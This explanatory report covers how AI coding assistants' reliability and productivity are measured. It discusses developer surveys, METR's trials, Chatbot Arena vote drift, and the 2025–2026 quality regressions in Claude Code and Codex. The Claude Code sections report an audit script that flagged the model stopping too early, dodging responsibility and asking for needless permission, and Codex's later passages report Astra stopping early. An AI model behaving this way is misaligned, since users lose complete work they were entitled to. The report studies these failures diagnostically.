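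Few practitioners test a model on a random sample of their own work, although this comes closest to measuring what they usually care about, which is how often the model fails at that work. A team could pick 100 tasks at random from last month's work, agree on what would count as a failure, and have someone check the model's answers. Picking the most memorable tasks would turn this into debug testing, which looks for failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur. The result would apply only to that model and harness, and only while the team's work stayed similar.

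### When disagreeing with a benchmark is not a mistake

Zhao argues that reliability depends on the user as well as the model, because people bring different tasks to it. For one user, a model's overall success rate is the sum, over all kinds of task, of

share of the user's work × success rate on that kind of task

Suppose model A succeeds on 95% of ordinary bug fixes and 60% of date code, while model B succeeds on 85% of both. On a benchmark made up of 90% bug fixes and 10% date code, A scores 91.5% and B scores 85%. For a programmer who works on a calendar app, with 30% bug fixes and 70% date code, A succeeds 70.5% of the time and B still succeeds 85%. The benchmark ranking is correct for its mix of tasks, but B is the better model for this programmer. The programmer would be wrong only to tell everyone else that B is better.

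People can also disagree about what counts as success. A maintainer who rejects a patch that passed every test applies a stricter standard than the benchmark, and a beginner who needs an explanation applies a different one. More accurate scoring wouldn't settle either disagreement, because the benchmark still wouldn't measure what these users care about.

Sometimes the user is mistaken about which model is better. If the programmer's work had the same mix of tasks and standard of success as the benchmark, A would be the better choice. But if the programmer tried each model on ten separate tasks, B would still come out ahead by chance about 20% of the time, and the two would tie about 26% of the time. Larger samples make this kind of mistake less likely. Websites such as Chatbot Arena pool many people's side-by-side comparisons, although their results can drift, as a later section describes.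 A programmer who prefers a lower-ranked model after ten tasks should check whether their work really differs from the benchmark's, and run more tasks if it doesn't.

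## Do practitioners know how well AI tools work for them?

A programmer who has used an assistant every day for months may see no point in testing it on a random sample of tasks, because they think they already know how well it works. Surveys record many such beliefs. A few experiments have also measured how much the tools helped the people who held these beliefs, and in the best-known one the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect.

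### What developers mean when they say they trust AI

In its latest annual survey of developers, Stack Overflow (2026) asked how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work, and 14,304 people answered.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
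| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% combines the four answers that begin with "I trust it". In 2025 Stack Overflow had asked a different question, about how much developers trusted the accuracy of the output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust".

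Suppose a developer expects a third of an assistant's answers to be wrong, and so reads every line before using it. In 2025 this developer would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust". In 2026 they could choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and be counted in the 87%, without having changed their mind.

The 31% is also puzzling. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives the 2025 results as 33% trust and 46% distrust, with 3% trusting the output highly. Stack Overflow's own blog post, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), put trust at 29%. Its press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), does include the 31% figure, but as the share of developers who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024. Someone may have copied the wrong number, or Stack Overflow may have calculated trust in a third way.

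The same data can also be reported as a fall in trust. If "trust" means trusting AI for many tasks, only 22.9% of developers trusted it in 2026, ten points below the 33% of the year before. This comparison is no better than Stack Overflow's. Even the reported fall in trust between 2024 and 2025 is uncertain, because the survey added a neutral option in 2025 that shifted some answers, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026).

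A question about whether developers view AI tools favourably gives a steadier comparison. Favourable answers rose from 59.7% in 2025 to 62.0% in 2026, and unfavourable ones from 20.4% to 21.5%. Opinion changed little between the two surveys, although different people answered them.

None of these answers includes a success rate, so they can't show whether developers' trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the tools are. A developer who can check a result in ten seconds may use an assistant that is wrong half the time. Consistent with this, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, where mistakes are presumably easier to spot. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

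Stated trust also varies for reasons that probably have little to do with the tools. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India said they trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. The same few models are unlikely to have been that much more accurate in India. Differences in work, experience and how people answer surveys could all contribute to the gap.

In a smaller survey, reported in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), 36% of developers agreed that they often trusted their tools more than themselves, and 47% disagreed. Heavier users were only slightly more trusting, and they worried as much as light users about becoming too reliant on AI. The paper suggests that developers learn to trust the tools as they use them, but people who already trusted the tools may have chosen to use them more.

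### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

To find out whether people are right about what AI does for them, researchers need to measure the effect and ask them about it in the same study. METR, the organisation whose maintainers reviewed AI patches, did both in a randomised trial that ran from February to June 2025, with coding tools that are now long out of date (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

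The 16 participants were experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, with even odds, whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks took two hours on average.

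METR also asked outside experts to forecast the result. They read a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter |
| The developers, forecast | 24% shorter |
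| The developers, looking back | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured increase in time taken runs from 2% to 39%, so the exact size of the slowdown is uncertain. But even a 2% increase is far from the 20% reduction that the developers thought they had experienced.

Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the difference AI made.

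Part of the explanation may be that nobody does the same task twice. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 with it. A developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. They can't check that estimate because they can only time the task as they did it, with AI.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle slightly more often. Some said that working with AI took less effort. The study found no clear evidence that mistaking less effort for less time explains the result, though the mistake would be easy to make.

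The team examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information about unwritten rules that the developers knew. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

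The study included only sixteen developers, who recorded their own times, and METR compared a sample of these with the screen recordings. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount to the rest, which suggests that lack of practice did not explain the result. The developers may still have been unusual, since people who relied heavily on AI might have been less willing to take part. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the result, and expected that the same tools could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

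### People don't always overestimate

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot in which participants seemed to underestimate the tool's benefit instead. Freelance programmers were asked to write a simple web server, and those with Copilot were 56% faster. Participants estimated the gain at only about 35%. The confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been about right.

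Everyone in that trial had the same small, self-contained task, while METR's developers worked in large projects they already knew. Lobentanzer thinks task complexity explains why one group gained time and the other lost it. If people expect roughly the same benefit from AI everywhere, they will underestimate it where the tool helps a lot and overestimate it where the tool slows them down. This would explain both results, but two trials are too few to establish it.

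People can also be right that a tool helps on average but wrong about whether it helps them. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Of these, 86.5% felt that they spent less time on documentation. Physicians who used the scribes more did spend slightly less time on it, but those who felt they had saved time were no more likely to have saved it. A hospital that asked its doctors whether the scribes helped would have received a broadly correct answer overall, but it couldn't have used their individual answers to decide who should keep one.

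### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. The design was similar, but METR paid participants $50 an hour instead of $150. The following February, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the data were too unreliable to show how much AI now helped.

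The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, so it isn't clear from these estimates alone whether AI saved time.

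The main problem was that some developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because the coin flip might have forced them to do them without AI. One developer told METR (2026) that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to two hours each. This cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

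METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that developers were likely getting more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year before. This is plausible, but the inference relies partly on developers' own beliefs about which tasks AI speeds up, and METR's first trial showed that such beliefs can be wrong. A developer may also refuse to work without AI because they enjoy using it. Still, developers are unlikely to confuse a two-hour job with a 20-hour one, and selection needn't be accurate on every task to hide a real gain.

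Other problems affected the time records. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long the first task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, or giving everyone a fixed set of tasks, although fixed tasks would no longer be the developers' own work.

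### What technical workers reported in 2026

With the experiment in trouble, METR used a survey as a cheaper way to collect evidence. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI tools affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported increase in the *value* of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR phrased the question.

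How much AI speeds up people's work and how much it increases the value of that work can differ a great deal, even if everybody answers honestly. Suppose an academic spends 36 hours a week on ordinary work and four hours using AI to build small websites that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 156 hours instead of 40, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But if hardly anyone needs the websites, AI has barely changed the value of the week's work.

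METR itself points out weaknesses in the survey. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Two questions about value should have produced matching answers but didn't. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be true, but 1.3 is close to the speedup that developers in the trial wrongly believed they had.

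METR examined the seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value. Two other claims seemed doubtful given what AI agents could do. One person appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was better described as an increase in output than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

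METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four possible reasons:

- They know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, and have corrected their estimates toward the truth.
- They know about it and have corrected too far.
- Their work includes different tasks from other people's.
- They are less able to switch to the kinds of task on which AI adds the most value.

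METR leans weakly toward the first explanation. If that explanation is right, teaching people about the trial might improve their judgement of their own tools. But the second would also produce low estimates, and it would be hard to tell an employee who had become more accurate from one who had only learned which answer sounded careful. Somebody would have to measure what AI does for METR's staff and compare it with what they say to separate the two explanations. The same goes for AI companies that poll their own employees.

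### Perceived and objective results

The trials and the survey come from one organisation, but Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, compare perceived and measured effects across a much wider literature. They reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 ways of measuring productivity or something related to it, from lines of code to developer satisfaction. For the 27 papers explicitly about productivity, they classified each result as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

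| Type of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived by developers (90 results) | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Objective (77 results) | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |

Developers' perceptions were positive more often than objective measurements were, but more than half of the objective results were also positive, so this review does not show that the gains are only perceived.

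Some survey questions give developers no clear way to report harm. If a developer disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool", they might mean the tool made no difference or slowed them down. Wittig and colleagues found that many questions had this fault, which would make perceived results less likely to be classed as "negative" even if developers judged their own work perfectly.

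The comparison also mixes different studies, tasks and measures. Developers in one study might report whether they felt faster, while researchers in another count the changes developers made to a project. Because several results often come from the same paper, Wittig and colleagues treat their statistical tests as exploratory. Classifying results by direction gives a small saving the same weight as a large one. The review is good evidence that the choice of measure affects how positive the literature looks, but it can't show how much the average developer overestimates AI.

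Developers may be right that AI makes them faster and still misjudge how much it helps their team. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry through to the firms' software output. With agents, colleagues took longer to review code, asked for revisions more often and left more comments. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in another study, in which developers wrote much more code with AI but their releases of new software didn't increase as much.

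### Speed is not reliability

Most of these studies measure time or output, not how often the tool gives an acceptable result. A tool can be equally reliable in two settings but save time in only one.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and an AI assistant gets it right 80% of the time. When it fails, the developer does the task from scratch. If prompting and checking take 20 minutes, the average time with AI is 20 + 0.2 × 60, or 32 minutes, which saves 28 minutes. In a huge project where prompting and checking take 50 minutes, the same success rate gives an average of 62 minutes, which is slower than working by hand.

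METR's first trial therefore doesn't show that the developers were wrong about how often the AI's code was acceptable, because nobody asked them to estimate that. They rejected most of its suggestions, so they don't seem to have trusted it blindly. In Wittig and colleagues' review, too, almost all the results about time were positive, but five of the eight results in which developers assessed the tools themselves were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output. Developers may believe both that a tool makes many mistakes and that it saves them time.

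METR's trial is indirectly relevant to reliability because it found that skilled people misjudged an AI tool's effect on their own work, even after many hours of using it. Success rates may be easier to judge than time saved, since a crash is visible, while estimating time saved requires imagining how the work would have gone without AI. But a developer who never notices a subtle bug will count the code as a success, and will have no more reason to correct that belief than the trial's participants had to correct theirs.

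### How "19% slower" became a slogan

METR's finding spread quickly, but without its conditions. Within weeks, Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* mentioned a recent "survey" that found AI coding assistants slow experienced engineers down. This was probably METR's trial, but the article called a randomised experiment a survey and didn't mention that the engineers were working on large projects they already knew.

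A year later, in July 2026, the Chinese portal Sina repeated the number in an item headlined *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), which means "AI coding causes developer efficiency to fall by 19%". The item's summary mentioned METR and experienced open-source developers, but someone who saw only the headline would take it as a general fact about current AI. The headline's figure is also wrong, because a developer whose tasks take 19% longer completes about 16% less per hour.

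People soon reduced the second trial to a slogan too. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, responded to posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley correctly pointed out that METR didn't consider the data reliable, but wrote that developers "won't work without" AI, when METR had said that this reluctance seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks.

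Vonk (2026), in *What AI code costs you after it is written*, argues that anyone still using the older 19% figure against AI is citing results for early-2025 tools and ignoring what METR published afterwards. Vonk thinks the trial is better evidence that developers can't reliably judge their own speed. This reading is closer to what METR found, but it also rests on 16 people using those early tools. In 2026, METR knew of no other field experiment that had compared perceived and measured gains for the same developers.

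## When users say a model has got worse, are they right?

A tool can change after people have made up their minds about it. Complaints that a model has "got dumber" have followed almost every widely used release. Users often add that the company has "nerfed" it, a term from video games for deliberately weakening something. Someone who says this is making three claims at once:

- The output is worse, meaning that the model fails more often than before on the same kind of task.
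- The provider changed something.
- The provider knowingly made the output worse, usually to save money or computing power.

The claims that a model's output has got worse, that the provider changed the model, and that the provider made it worse on purpose each need their own evidence. Output can get worse without any action by the provider, for example because a user has started giving an assistant longer tasks. A provider can also change a model without making it worse, or make it worse by accident.

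*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was an early attempt to test such complaints. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT and found that they behaved differently on several tasks, which showed that a product could change while its name stayed the same. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour was not necessarily a loss of ability. For example, the June version of GPT-4 often failed the coding test because it put formatting marks around its code, so the text no longer ran exactly as written.

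### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Users can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines whether they do, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, calls it a tie or chooses "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote.

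The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 that compared two frozen models, whose weights did not change after release. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, and overall from 15.5% to 23.3%.

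Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how people vote. Each voter has an acceptance threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept, and perceives the two answers as having qualities a and b. The voter rejects both answers when

max(a, b) < r

Suppose a voter rates two answers 6 and 7 out of 10 and accepts anything that scores at least 5. They vote for the 7. A year later, after using better models, they expect at least an 8, so they reject the same two answers, although they would still prefer the 7 if they had to choose. They would also reject both if their threshold had stayed at 5 but they had learned to spot more mistakes and now rated the answers 3 and 4. The votes are the same whether the voter raised their threshold or learned to spot more mistakes, and the study counts both as becoming pickier.

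If voters had just become careless, they would have picked the stronger model less consistently. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that chose a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). That share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, but few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of early models.

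The researchers repeated the analysis on different subsets of votes to test other explanations.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 points |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 points |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions | 1.41 points |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points |
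| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

One alternative explanation is that early enthusiasts gave way to sceptics. In that case the average verdict could become harsher without anyone changing their mind. But the rise also appeared among 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. The strictest comparison, of the same voter judging the same two models more than a month apart, gave the largest estimate, although it included only 1,292 voters and had a wide margin of error. (A "voter" here is a network address, which several people in an office might share.)

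Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests they brought higher standards, perhaps from using other AI products. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, so the change seems to build up slowly.

The models on the site improved a great deal. The average model in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against the average model of May 2023, but the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 19.4% to 20.6% over the period. Anyone who tracked the frozen models one by one would have concluded that 17 of the 18 most frequently judged had got worse. Subtracting the monthly changes measured on other models' pairs reduced the average rise in these 18 models' rejection rates from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Frozen models can therefore be used to work out how much of a fall in ratings comes from the judges.

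The main weakness is that the data don't include the text of the prompts, and people may have learned to ask questions that expose a model's faults. Adjusting for language, topic and seven measures of difficulty barely changed the result, but the most direct check, on prompts that recurred often, was too imprecise to show that standards had risen at all. Arena's voters are also people who like comparing AI models. The data stop in August 2024, so the study can't show whether standards are still rising.

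The title also overstates what the study shows. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 model names that could refer to different versions over time, and those are the products that might have got worse. Their result shows that people can become less satisfied with a model that hasn't changed, but not that any particular complaint is mistaken. The drift is also slow, at less than one point in two weeks, so it can't easily explain a sudden wave of complaints. Such a wave could come from a real fault, or from one popular post that encourages others to share their failures.

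### Server faults at Anthropic and OpenAI

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse or inconsistent, and they were right. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in Anthropic's public incident log, records that the company found several causes and closed the incident on 17 September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company found three technical faults and admitted it had taken too long to notice them. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and lower-quality wording appeared more often than it should have.

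The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

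The share of users affected is much larger than the usual share of requests affected because each user sends many messages. If 1% of messages go wrong at random, about 30% of users who send 36 messages would be affected at least once, and the other 70% would see no problem.

InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders couldn't check this, but the three faults explain the complaints without a deliberate cut in quality.

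A month later, OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, with a less clear-cut result. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the product's lead and his team moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers, triaged more than 100 user reports a day, and assigned a group of engineers to think of possible causes and test them one by one. They found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline.

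They did find several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A bug that sometimes made Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They also found that users were working differently. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues from there. More sessions were using this feature, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. A user whose conversations had grown longer could therefore be right that the output was worse, even if the model had not changed.

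### The AMD audit of Claude Code

The best-documented dispute of this kind began in early 2026, when Claude Code users complained that it ignored instructions, took shortcuts and made more mistakes. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. It covered 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 blocks of the model's written reasoning. Laurenzo concluded that Claude had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

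Its main finding was that Claude used to read several files before changing anything, but now tended to start editing straight away. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. Laurenzo's team also had a script that detected when Claude stopped too early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The script found no cases before 8 March, then about ten a day until the end of the month.

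This is much better evidence than a typical complaint because it counts behaviour over thousands of sessions instead of relying on memory. But it comes from one team, and it compares two periods without a fixed set of tasks. If the team had moved on to simpler work, Claude might have needed to read less. Laurenzo described the work as very consistent, which makes such a change less likely.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the programming forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He argued that the audit's interpretation of some of its data was probably wrong, because Anthropic had started hiding Claude's reasoning from users and the logs on a user's computer might omit reasoning that had taken place. He also listed two changes that could have reduced how much Claude reasoned. Since 9 February, the new Opus 4.6 model had set the length of its own reasoning, and in early March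 Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" setting from high to medium, though users could change it back.

Someone who identified themselves as the audit's author rejected this explanation in the same discussion. They had already set the effort to maximum and turned off the feature that let the model decide how much to reason. They accused Anthropic of secretly varying the amount of reasoning with the load on its servers, cutting it to about a tenth of its former depth for a month, and hiding the reasoning so that customers wouldn't notice.

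On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Dates | Intended benefit | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared after an hour without activity | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn |
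| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The clearing bug fits the complaints especially well. Suppose a programmer asked Claude to fix a fault, went to lunch and then carried on. Anthropic meant the software to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the programmer came back, but it kept deleting all but the latest piece. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and seemed forgetful.

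All three changes were to the harness or its settings, and the developer Willison (2026) noted that the models themselves had not caused the problems. Companies that used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) saw none of these effects. Users who said Claude Code had got worse were right, but few could have told that Opus 4.6 itself had not.

### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the faults

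Anthropic's tests detected that the lower effort setting slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks. The company judged this a good trade, but it misjudged what users wanted and later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

The clearing bug got through human and automated code reviews, as well as several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a short automated test would never reach. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Many employees were not using the public version, and when staff did test it, one of the experiments hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

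The instruction to write shorter messages told Claude to use at most 25 words between actions and, in most cases, at most 100 in its final answer. It had passed several weeks of testing, and engineers found the 3% drop only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to these instructions, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

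### What each side got wrong

The audit correctly reported that Claude Code's behaviour had changed, and InfoQ (2026) found that the audit's description of the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's. The claim that Anthropic had secretly cut reasoning had much weaker support. Logs on a customer's computer can show what Claude did, but not why Anthropic changed it. Cherny's point about hidden reasoning was also a fair objection to some of the measurements.

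Anthropic's first explanation was incomplete. When Cherny replied, the clearing bug had already been active for more than a week, and changing settings couldn't fix it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, describes users who felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that they were largely to blame. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions another theory, that users were getting used to something that once felt magical. The Arena study makes that theory plausible in general, but accepting it here would have led people to dismiss real faults.

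The three changes don't explain everything in the audit either. It reported that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February, before any of the changes were made. If the author really had set the effort to maximum, the lower default wouldn't have affected their sessions. The script also began catching problems around 8 March, more than two weeks before the clearing bug. Some of this could come from a change in the team's work or from the hidden reasoning, or Anthropic may not have found every cause.

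Anthropic lowered Claude's default effort deliberately, knowing that this would reduce quality somewhat, and announced the change in a pop-up message that many users apparently missed. It didn't intend the clearing bug. All three changes would have reduced processing or output, and Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, so people understandably suspected that a shortage of computing power was the reason for the changes. Anthropic denied that it was, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary.

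In news coverage, Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The tests compared two different models and found almost no difference, so they provide little evidence about whether Claude Code declined in March.

### What 50 tasks a day can detect

A 3% drop is very hard to see from outside. When a system has a true success rate p and somebody tests it on n tasks, the standard error, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is

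√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a success rate of 50% and 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A system that never changes would score between about 36% and 64% on most days. A user who sees it solve 27 tasks on Monday and 21 on Tuesday has no good reason to think it has changed.

Marginlab, an independent tracker, tested Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and raised an alert about a decline in January 2026. One day's result could have revealed only a very large drop. A month of 1,500 runs brings the standard error down to about 1.3 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for a monthly score four points below a well-measured baseline.

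However, averaging over a month hides short faults. If performance falls by ten points for three days and then recovers, the monthly average falls by only one point. Anthropic's instruction to write shorter messages was in place for four days. That was long enough for 200 test runs, with a standard error of 3.5 points, which is larger than the drop the instruction caused.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose a tracker raises an alarm whenever the day's score falls in the lowest 5% of scores that an unchanged system would produce. Even if the system never changes, the tracker has a 79% chance of raising at least one alarm over 30 days.

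Even a reliable alert doesn't show what caused the drop. Marginlab tested Claude Code as a whole, so a lower score could come from the model, the harness or the servers. The score also doesn't show whether anyone intended the drop, or how the tool performs on other kinds of work.

### Comparing the same tasks

Testers can detect smaller changes if they give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare the results task by task. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, recommend a form of McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the tasks that one version got right and the other got wrong. If neither version is better, these tasks should be as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

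Suppose the old version solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 52. Both columns below have these overall scores, but the evidence that the new version is worse is much stronger in the first.

| | Few results changed | Many results changed |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 50 | 36 |
| Both versions wrong | 38 | 24 |
| Old right, new wrong | 10 | 24 |
| Old wrong, new right | 2 | 16 |
| Chance of a split at least this bad if neither is better | 2% | 13% |

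Luck is an unlikely explanation when ten of only 12 changed results are worse, but it is quite plausible when 24 of 40 are.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used this test on methods for running models more cheaply. In one case, they took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and stored part of its working memory less precisely to save space. Its accuracy on 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 percentage points. About 9% of the results changed, with roughly 1,240 going from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If the cheaper version were just as accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 59,000 tries. Under an earlier rule of thumb, any drop of up to two points was considered negligible, so this one would have been overlooked.

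Another cheaper version changed almost as many results (8.7%), but the improvements and failures cancelled out, and the test correctly did not flag it. Even running the original model twice with the same settings changed 1.3% of the results, because tiny rounding errors can change an answer. A user who repeats an old prompt and gets a worse answer therefore has very little evidence that the model has got worse.

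When the two versions usually agree, the paired test needs far fewer tasks than testing each version on a separate set. If 10% of results change, detecting a three-point drop four times out of five takes about 690 tasks with the paired test, and about 3,400 tasks per version with separate sets. The advantage is smaller for systems whose answers vary more from run to run. When the researchers added a little randomness to the small Llama model, about 20% of its results changed each time.

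Practitioners can use the same idea on a small scale if they prepare before they suspect a problem. Someone could save 50 ordinary tasks, with the model's answers and a note of which were acceptable, and run them again after complaints begin. If five results change, the probability that all five go from acceptable to unacceptable by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%. A test this small would catch only a fairly large decline. They would also have to judge the old and new answers together, without knowing which are which, in case their own standards have risen.

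### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini in autumn 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew complaints within days of its release in September 2026, and some of them were right. On 12 September, the head of Codex announced that his team had fixed several faults, according to the Chinese outlet 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). Some add-on instructions written for older models had interfered with Astra, sometimes by preventing it from checking its own work. An optional experiment had made it stop too early or answer old messages for roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. OpenAI had also misconfigured some servers, which measurably lowered quality for the requests they handled.

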